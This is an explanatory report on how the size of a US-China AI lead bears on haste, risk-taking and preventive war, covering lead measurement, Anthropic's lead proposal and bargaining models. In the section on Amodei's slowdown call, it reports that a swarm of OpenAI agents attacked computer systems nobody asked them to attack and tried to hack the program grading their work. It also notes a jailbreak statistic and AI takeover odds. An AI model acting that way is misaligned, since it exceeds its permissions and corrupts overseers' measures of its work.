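# How the size of a national AI lead affects haste, risk-taking and predictability between rival powers

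## What a national AI lead is, and how it might make rivals hasty or calm

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one state is ahead of a rival in AI. The United States and China have the strongest AI systems, and the United States has been ahead since 2023. People who advise governments disagree about how the size of a lead affects the two rivals' behaviour, including whether a wide lead gives both of them time and makes them less willing to take risks, and whether a very small lead makes them erratic.

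Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible because a large lead gives them "breathing room" to slow their own development. Qian quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington had a clear answer. Other people fear a wide lead. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), warn in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a state that saw its rival close to building a superweapon might attack with the weapons it already had, perhaps nuclear ones, because waiting looked worse.

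Both sides speak of "the lead" as if it were one quantity. It is at least three.

### Months, scores and chips

A national AI lead is usually measured in months. An analyst takes the trailing country's best model, finds when the leading country first had a model that good, and counts the months between the two models. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests into a single scale. On that scale, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

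A lead can also be a difference in scores on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, or in computing power, meaning the number and quality of each state's advanced chips. Computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model a state can put to work. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues against relying on test scores alone, because two states with equally good models could still be far apart in a war if one had a million of the newest chips and the other had only older, slower ones.

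These measures often disagree, and so do two versions of the same measure. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated that it was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis chooses by hand how much each test counts, and 58% of the total comes from short coding problems and agent tasks (jobs that a model carries out over many steps). Epoch AI estimates from the data how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Kimi K3 was excellent at coding but trailed a seven-month-old American model on advanced mathematics, so it looked closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index.

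Even whether a lead seems to be growing or shrinking can depend on the test. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported an analyst's finding that the American lead on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk to a record low of 3%. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers had recently changed their method. A minister who read only one of these articles would therefore get an idea of the rivalry that depended on which one it was.

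A five-month lead normally means that the trailing state has now reached the level the leader reached five months ago. A government that wants to know how long it could pause before a rival caught up needs a forecast of how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 put the backward-looking gap in July 2026 at five to six months. For the forward-looking gap, measured from the release of Anthropic's strongest model that April, the central estimate was 11 months, with a plausible range from under nine to over 14.

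### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead in months also changes its meaning when progress speeds up. The arithmetic is easiest with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. If horizons double every *D* months, then a lead of *L* months means that the leader's models can do tasks longer by a factor of

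$$2^{L/D}.$$

*METR Time Horizons* records METR's older estimate that the length of task AI models can manage doubled every seven months. At that pace, a six-month lead multiplies task length by 2^(6/7), or about 1.8. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises the factor to 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the trailing state's best model can manage a ten-hour task, the leader's could manage an 18-hour task at the old pace and a 32-hour task at the new one. A lead of about three months now gives the advantage that six months used to give.

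With test scores, the effect is reversed. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. The rate for older, non-reasoning models was six points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. The rate may have risen again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If the whole frontier rose at twice the 14-point rate, a seven-point gap would equal three months.

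ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratio between the two rivals in the example depends on the doubling time, so it is more certain than the claim that either rival's models can do ten-hour tasks. However, the same ratio does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown, either, that a state whose models can do tasks three times as long is three times as strong in any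 militarily important respect.

### Direction, durability and knowledge

Two leads of the same size can have opposite effects if one is growing and the other is shrinking. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch borrow the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from Nick Mulder of Cornell University for the now-or-never pressure on leaders who think their position will only get worse. They worry that China's leaders, briefly at parity with the United States (a lead so small that either side could plausibly be ahead soon), might decide to move against Taiwan because they expect to fall behind again.

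A lead's durability is how long it would last if the leader stopped trying to extend it. Leads in AI models have tended not to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a rival to it four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that this was partly because OpenAI's release proved that the approach worked. They contrast this with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that no one can copy from a paper. They see one possible exception in AI that improves AI, which could compound a small lead into a lasting one, but they doubt that it would because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to slow the leader down.

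Preponderance is a lead so large that neither side expects a reversal soon. It does not necessarily give the leading state a decisive advantage, which would let it impose its will on the rival despite the rival's weapons. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was vastly stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. A trailing state with nuclear weapons would be much harder to coerce. But its behaviour may depend on whether its leaders *fear* that the leading state is close to a decisive advantage, and they can fear this even when it is not true.

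This matters more because governments can't see the lead clearly, and a rival has to guess its size. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reported an estimate of one model's time horizon that ranged from five to 66 hours. Companies also hold models back. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its strongest model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, and six weeks is a sizeable part of a lead of five or six months. METR did see unreleased models, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

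Each government acts on how large it believes the lead is, and that belief can differ from the evidence even when the evidence is public. Qian observes that China has remained months behind on benchmarks while people in Washington have kept describing it as catching up or about to win, often because of its electricity supply or its pool of engineers. Qian thinks neither does much to close the gap while China is short of advanced chips.

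### Four propositions

The disagreement about leads comes down to four claims.

- A large lead calms the leader. A government that is well ahead can delay a release, run more tests or argue for another month without losing its place, and it has little to gain from a gamble.
- A large lead alarms the trailing state. Its leaders fear that the gap will turn into a decisive advantage, and they begin to consider sabotage, a reckless programme of their own, or war.
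- A small lead makes both hurry. If a few weeks' delay can cost first place, each side cuts its checks short and expects the other to do the same.
- A small lead makes both careful. Neither side can count on winning a confrontation, and each faces a rival strong enough to punish a mistake.

A large lead can calm the leader and alarm the trailing state at the same time, and the leader's calm would do little good if the trailing state attacked. Prasad and Welch reject the claim about alarm because they think a growing American lead would deter China from risky moves. The claim about calm is also open to doubt, since a government with time to spare may use it to press on and make its lead permanent.

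The claims about small leads may describe different decisions, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Two states that are nearly level in AI might rush to build it but be very reluctant to fight over it. Mateusz describes a future in which both sides advance at about the same pace and neither dares to strike first. The rivals still fight through proxies and make displays of force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and any of these could escalate.

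Whether a small lead produces haste should also depend on the value of coming first. Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent prize, from indefinite ones, in which a competitor can make up any loss later. Near a finish line, a few weeks can decide who wins. Arbel and Tokson think that the AI race has no finish line, and that governments rush because they believe it has one.

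### The security dilemma, and two reasons to strike first

A rivalry can intensify even when neither side wants it to. International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state takes measures to defend itself, a second state sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. AI can easily create this situation because the same chips can be used for defence or attack. Suppose the leading state builds large data centres to protect its networks. The trailing state cannot tell from outside whether they will be used to train a model that attacks networks, so it builds data centres too. The leader knows its own intentions were defensive, so it takes this response as proof that its rival's are hostile. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an "AI race" can start this cycle by itself, because each round of investment becomes evidence that the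 race is real.

If one side becomes fearful enough, it may consider attacking first, for either of two reasons. In a preventive attack, a state tries to keep a rival from growing stronger later, though the rival is neither attacking nor preparing to attack. In a pre-emptive attack, the state strikes because it believes the rival is about to. Writers on AI often blur the two. Arbel and Tokson, and also Mateusz, use "preemptive" for a state that attacks to keep its rival from obtaining a decisive AI system, which is a preventive motive. Japan's 1941 attack on the United States was also partly preventive, according to Prasad and Welch, who draw on Mulder. Japanese leaders expected their dependence on the United States to grow, so they believed they had a limited time to act.

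Pre-emption and prevention need different remedies. Better warning systems and a direct telephone line can calm a government that is considering pre-emption because it wrongly thinks missiles are coming. They do nothing for a government that is considering a preventive strike because it fears where the lead will leave it in five years, since a rising state has no sure way to bind itself not to use its future strength. The leading state can have a preventive motive too. Mateusz notes that a state that expects to win might still strike to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as it can.

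### What would count as evidence

A decision is rushed when the people making it consider fewer options, or make fewer checks, because they think delay is dangerous. A fast decision is not necessarily rushed, since a government that has rehearsed a decision for years can make it well in an afternoon. To identify a rushed decision, a historian needs to know how long it took, how many alternatives the deciders considered, which safety steps they dropped, and what they said about the risks of waiting.

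Risk appetite is the willingness to accept a chance of disaster for a chance of gaining or keeping the lead. Officials sometimes express it openly. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of systems that do not reliably do what people want. Such statements are weaker evidence of risk appetite than a cancelled test, because officials also make them to win budgets.

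Volatility is how often and how sharply the lead, or the rivals' policies, change. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September. Policy is volatile when a government keeps reversing itself, for example by imposing a ban, lifting it and imposing it again. Predictability is how well each side can foresee what the other will do next. The best evidence that it is lacking is a record from the time showing that one side was surprised by the other's move. Predictability is different from calm, because a rival can be consistently reckless, or cautious and still surprising.

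A naval race, a nuclear monopoly and a contest in AI have little in common on the surface, and it is easy to pick from each the detail that suits a favourite theory. Comparing them fairly means asking the same four questions of every case:

1. How large was the lead?
2. How large did each side believe it was?
3. Which way was it moving?
4. What did each side then do, and how fast?

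## The proposal that the United States secure a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic, which would profit from a wide American lead, makes the fullest argument that such a lead would steady the rivalry. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic wants policymakers to bring about the wide lead and thinks their decisions in 2026 will determine whether it happens. Even a 12-month lead would be about double the five to six months that scaling01 measured in July 2026.

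The argument for the proposal is that computing power decides who leads, so tighter controls on chips and on copying would widen the American lead. On this view, a wide lead is safer than a close race, which would push companies to release models sooner and governments to regulate less. Talks with China about safety would also go best with the United States far ahead.

### From chips to months

With more chips, developers can train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better training methods. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound into a lasting advantage in models as AI does more of the research itself. American export controls stop companies from selling China the most advanced chips, and China can't yet make enough of its own. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer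 Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

The overall gap in chips is also very large. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, while China had about one million and its companies could rent almost another million in South-East Asia. Even counting the rented chips, the United States leads by about 15 to one, yet its lead in models is around half a year.

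Anthropic blames three kinds of leak. Smugglers bring chips into China, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies can also train models on American chips in foreign data centres, because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Finally, Chinese companies distil American models by training their own models on the answers, which Anthropic says they collect through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed these routes.

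Anthropic gives no calculation for the range of 12 to 24 months. Export controls also can't block everything that keeps Chinese models close to American ones. For example, knowing that an approach works helped DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI in reasoning models. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

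If the dangerous period is short, delaying China may be enough for the proposal to work. Nick Brown, a guest on ChinaTalk, wants to ban exports to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. China has been importing about 90 a year, and at that rate it could come close to the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. A ban could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

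### Whether the next two years are decisive

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the dangerous period is short. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's date has since changed to 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such AI is two years away.

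Ding's other objection is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, is slow. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability in weeks, but the more than ten general-purpose technologies Ding has studied all took far longer. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more. For example, they may speed up China's development of a chip industry that future American controls could not restrict.

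Ding's complaint about dates is weaker now, because AI progress has sped up sharply since he made it. The point about diffusion is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every use of AI. Software can spread very quickly. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a fleet of drones needs factories and trained crews, however good the model that steers it. A 12-month lead might therefore matter almost immediately in hacking but hardly at all in a naval battle.

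Slow diffusion would also give China less reason to panic about a wide lead. If AI takes a decade to shift the military balance, a 24-month lead can't soon become a decisive advantage.

### A lead as a margin of error

The idea that a lead gives a country time to make AI safer was already familiar when Anthropic adopted it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set it out in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself enormously within months. The United States would be unable to slow down during this period if its lead were only two months. With a "healthy lead" of about two years, it could stop for six months at a critical moment or give a large share of its chips to safety research, which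 Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" part of the lead.

Anthropic describes the same pressure in milder terms, as a push to release models before testing them properly.

The evidence for the proposal is about how Chinese labs behave now. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When a US government testing centre used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals), one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

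These figures show that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones, but they don't show that the close race is the cause. A company may skip tests because it is behind and wants to catch up, and pushing it further behind could then make it more careless. The American models in the comparison also came from companies with Chinese rivals only months behind, and those models still refused most of the requests.

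### How to spend a lead

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and both states normally improve their AI at the same speed. The leader then stops improving its models for three months to work on safety. The trailing state carries on, so by the end of the pause it is only nine months behind. If its spies also steal training methods during the pause that save it four months of work, the lead falls to five months.

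In general, if *L* is the lead and *P* the length of the pause, both in months, the remaining lead is

$$L_{\text{after}} = L - rP - c.$$

Here *r* is the trailing state's speed during the pause, with 1 as its normal speed, and *c* is the number of months it gains by theft or copying. In the example, the remaining lead is 12 − 3 − 4 = 5 months. If the leader had started only six months ahead, the same pause and theft would have put it a month behind.

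The pause accounts for only three of the seven months lost. The theft would have shortened the lead by four months even without a pause, so a leader that prevented it could pause for four months longer with the same lead remaining.

The sum also shows why Anthropic might care about the top of its range. A cautious government wouldn't use up its whole lead, partly because it can't measure the lead precisely. Suppose it wants to keep six months in reserve and expects to lose four to theft. It could then pause for two months with a 12-month lead, and for 14 months, seven times as long, with a 24-month lead.

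Copying can work differently from a single theft. If a trailing state does no original research and always reproduces what the leader had 12 months earlier, a three-month pause by the leader narrows the gap only temporarily. The trailing state keeps advancing during the pause, and the gap shrinks to nine months. A year after the pause began, it reaches the point where the leader stopped. It then has nothing new to copy for three months, and the gap grows back to 12.

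AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this point to argue for American limits even without Chinese agreement. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive's *America First* likewise asks whether the United States, as the only country that can produce a frontier model, could slow down alone. China does plenty of original research, so it is somewhere between the copier and the independent rival. But Anthropic says Chinese labs depend on distillation, and the more they do, the less of its lead the United States would lose by pausing.

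How much the time would improve safety is much less certain. AI Futures Project illustrates the possible benefit with invented numbers. In its example, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A regulated pace that still kept the United States ahead of China might cut that chance to about 40%, which is still appallingly high.

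The group would also rather slow down late than early, because mistakes are more dangerous later and more capable AI can help with the safety research. A government that followed this advice would keep its lead for now and use it to slow down later. China's leaders would find it hard to tell that government from one that never intended to slow down.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Amodei, one of the signatories, said slowing development was now necessary.

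Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but more slowly, and proposes three steps:

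1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as reported in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. He expects those projects to take risks that American companies carefully avoid. Even if the projects escaped disaster, he thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

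The essay therefore combines a domestic slowdown with pressure on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Amodei also wants cooperation with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

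The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible in principle, since a state can hold its rival back and then use the months it gains to slow down. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and scaling01's central forecast was that China would need 11 months to catch up. If democracies can slow only by the size of their lead, an 11-month lead would not give them even one extra year. To get two, they would need a much wider lead or China's agreement to slow down as well.

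Neither government welcomed the plan. President Trump called the push for a government slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering".

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

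A lead helps safety only if someone decides to use the extra time for safety work. Trump refused to slow down while the United States was ahead, and cited its rival as the reason. A president with a 24-month lead might feel secure enough to slow down, or might still refuse because the same argument remained popular.

Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 does not include a pause. The American lead is growing, and allies side with the United States and extend that lead further. Aschenbrenner's argument gives a government even less reason to stop. If a government believes that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence means "complete dominance", even over a rival with nuclear weapons, it has a strong motive to keep going until it has won.

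Some companies seem more willing to give up an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within 48 hours. But endorsing an essay requires very little sacrifice, and Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety draws other companies into a race to superintelligence.

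The case for a national lead has a serious gap, because the United States could be two years ahead of China while its own companies were weeks apart. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, all of the few labs at the frontier are American, so they would still be competing with one another. OpenAI's agents went on their hacking spree while the United States was months ahead. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns about corner-cutting under competition in a chapter for a volume from RAND and Perry World House, and a company can face that pressure from a domestic competitor as well as a Chinese one.

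Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that if one major developer refused to slow down, the world would face almost as much risk as if all of them refused. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law.

The best reply is that a government can regulate all the companies in its own country but not those in a rival country. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could impose limits on American companies today with almost no preparation. A national lead would remove the strongest excuse for not doing so, but Congress or the president would still have to act.

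Anthropic also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Curbs on distillation and on Chinese companies' chips would weaken its competitors, and an agreed slowdown could help Anthropic stay in first place. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice companies' "commercial advantage". This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic too. But it is a reason to be more wary of claims that outsiders can't check, such as the figure of 12 to 24 months.

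### Talks from far ahead

Anthropic says that the prospects for productive talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage, but says little about why. Aschenbrenner argues that China's leaders will accept a deal once they see that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and rules on safety. He thinks no treaty would hold while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

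China would have to trust the promise of a state about to become overwhelmingly strong, a difficulty scholars call the commitment problem. As the lead widens, the trailing state needs such a guarantee more and is less able to enforce it.

Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the effect of competition depends on circumstances. Ding also argues that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants. The harm would be greatest if chips turned out to be a good way to verify that each side was keeping an agreement, presumably because the controls would make China less willing to rely on American hardware. Ding accepts that the controls might be worthwhile despite this harm, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

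Singer expects that Beijing's opposition to a slowdown could soften as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, a US lead of 12 to 24 months could delay that change by a year or two.

The limited evidence so far doesn't clearly support either side. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American lead was then well short of 12 months and export controls were in force, so some cooperation was possible without a commanding lead and despite the controls. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment for either government than a limit on how fast it may build AI.

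A wide lead could also frighten China out of talking at all. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who, after the release of Mythos Preview, described China as sharpening swords while its rival mounted a machine gun. Anthropic takes this as a sign of how much is at stake and expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard thinks the same advantage could make China feel it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became durable. Aschenbrenner shares this fear, and *Situational Awareness* proposes offering China a deal partly to avoid a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage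 the winning side.

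## The danger of preventive attack, and the proposal to keep rivals level by threat of sabotage

Some German generals in 1914 wanted war before Russia had finished building up its army, and some Americans in the late 1940s wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a stock of atomic bombs. If AI shifts power as fast as its developers expect, a wide American lead of 12 to 24 months could tempt China to launch a preventive attack for the same reason. The United States could also be tempted, if it built very powerful AI first and then saw China about to catch up.

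War destroys so much that two rivals should be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One reason is that nothing holds a rising state to its promises once it is strong, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell later argued that this problem leads to war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

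### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period the rising state proposes a split, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. A war permanently decides who gets the prize, and each side loses 0.1 in that period and every later one.

The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today. Fighting at once is therefore worth

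$$2 \times 0.7 - 2 \times 0.1 = 1.2.$$

The value of peace to the declining state depends on how far its chance of winning is about to fall. If it falls to 0.4, a war in the second period would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the declining state, so the rising state will offer only 0.3 then. In the first period it can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is then worth up to 1.3, more than the 1.2 from attacking now, so the two can make a deal. If the chance falls to 0.2, the second offer shrinks to 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.1, and the declining state attacks.

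Both sides lose by this war. The rising state gets 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 from it, and would much rather keep 0.7 and let the declining state have 1.3. But that bargain requires the rising state to hand over 0.3 in the second period, when the declining state could get only 0.1 by fighting. The declining state knows in advance that the rising state will then have no reason to give up so much.

The declining state is equally strong today in both versions, so its present lead can't explain why only one of them ends in war. If *p*₁ is its chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance later and *c* the cost of war per period, it attacks when

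$$p_1 - p_2 > 1 - p_1 + c.$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the declining state can tolerate a fall of at most 0.4 in one period.

Adding a third period shows why the speed of decline matters. An immediate war is now worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.2 in the second period and stays there, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so it attacks. If the chance instead falls to 0.55 in the second period and reaches 0.2 only in the third, the declining state could still get 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 by fighting in the second period, so the rising state has to offer it that much over the last two periods. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and there is no war, although the total decline is the same. A large lead that stays constant gives neither side this reason to attack.

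The present balance still matters, mainly because it affects which state is tempted to attack. In the two-period version, a state with an even chance of winning never attacks, however far that chance is about to fall, because war is worth only 0.8 to it and the rising state can offer it 1 today. The danger in that version comes from a leader losing its lead. With a longer future, a trailing state can be tempted too. If ten more periods follow the first, a state whose chance of winning is about to slip from 0.3 to 0.2 gets 2.2 by fighting and at most 2 by waiting. A government that believes AI will set the balance of power for decades is in roughly that position.

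Other countries can sometimes help rivals solve the commitment problem. Agreements last when breaking them has serious consequences, and Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that these consequences come mainly from other countries. Those countries could do little to a state that had gained a decisive advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore considers a more unusual solution, in which the United States would train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The United States may not want to restrict itself so tightly, and China would need some way to check that the AI really had the rule.

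### Which side would attack

The fullest study of these pressures comes from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on security. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks, could lead to preventive war. They concluded that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive attacks in general rather than only wars, and also finds that attacks to preserve a monopoly are more likely than attacks to prevent one.

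Four variables do most of the work in the RAND analysis, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises it:

- what kind of shift in power the leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether the leaders think conflict with this rival is coming anyway, including conflict over extortionate demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

The commitment problem suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous than a trailing state. The monopolist's chance of winning a war is at its peak and will fall when the rival catches up. It also knows that the technology works, whereas a trailing state would have to risk war on a forecast that it will. If that is right, a wide American lead would be most dangerous near its end, because Washington would have little reason to attack while the lead looked likely to last and much more once it was about to vanish.

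The word "unlikely" rests on judgement, because nobody has fought a war over AGI. RAND considers an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think that the change will be rapid and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a problem for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. Anthropic often does this. Amodei's image of medieval swordsmen facing marines is meant to persuade democracies to stay ahead, but Chinese military leaders can also read it.

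Washington think tanks already discuss such attacks openly. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. For a state that has fallen behind, Stokes considers sabotage, then cyberattack, and finally missiles and bombs, which the report describes as the most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented this as a call to bomb China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which likened such talk to terrorism and warned that the idea could enter official policy. An exercise is not a plan to attack, but a rival has to guess whether one lies behind it. Stokes also thinks that AGI would not bring dominance until a state had put it to use,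 which weakens the case for an early attack.

### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing them

Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal, or force it to give up anything vital. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). It disputes an assumption behind most of the argument so far, that a state with much better AI could do what it liked to its rival.

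To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy every enemy weapon in one strike or stop every weapon the enemy sent. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, and the trailing state could cheaply add decoys. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so not even a very clever AI could reliably estimate its chances. If the leader had a near-perfect missile shield, the trailing state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but still can't invade it or make it disarm.

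Nuclear weapons change the result of the two-period example because each side would lose more in a war. If each side lost 0.3 per period instead of 0.1, an immediate attack would be worth 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 to the declining state. The rising state could offer more than that in the first period alone, so the declining state would have no reason to fight, however fast it was falling behind. It could also still make a strong nuclear threat after falling behind. If Fearon is right, a wide American lead would not endanger China's survival, and China would have much less reason to panic about it.

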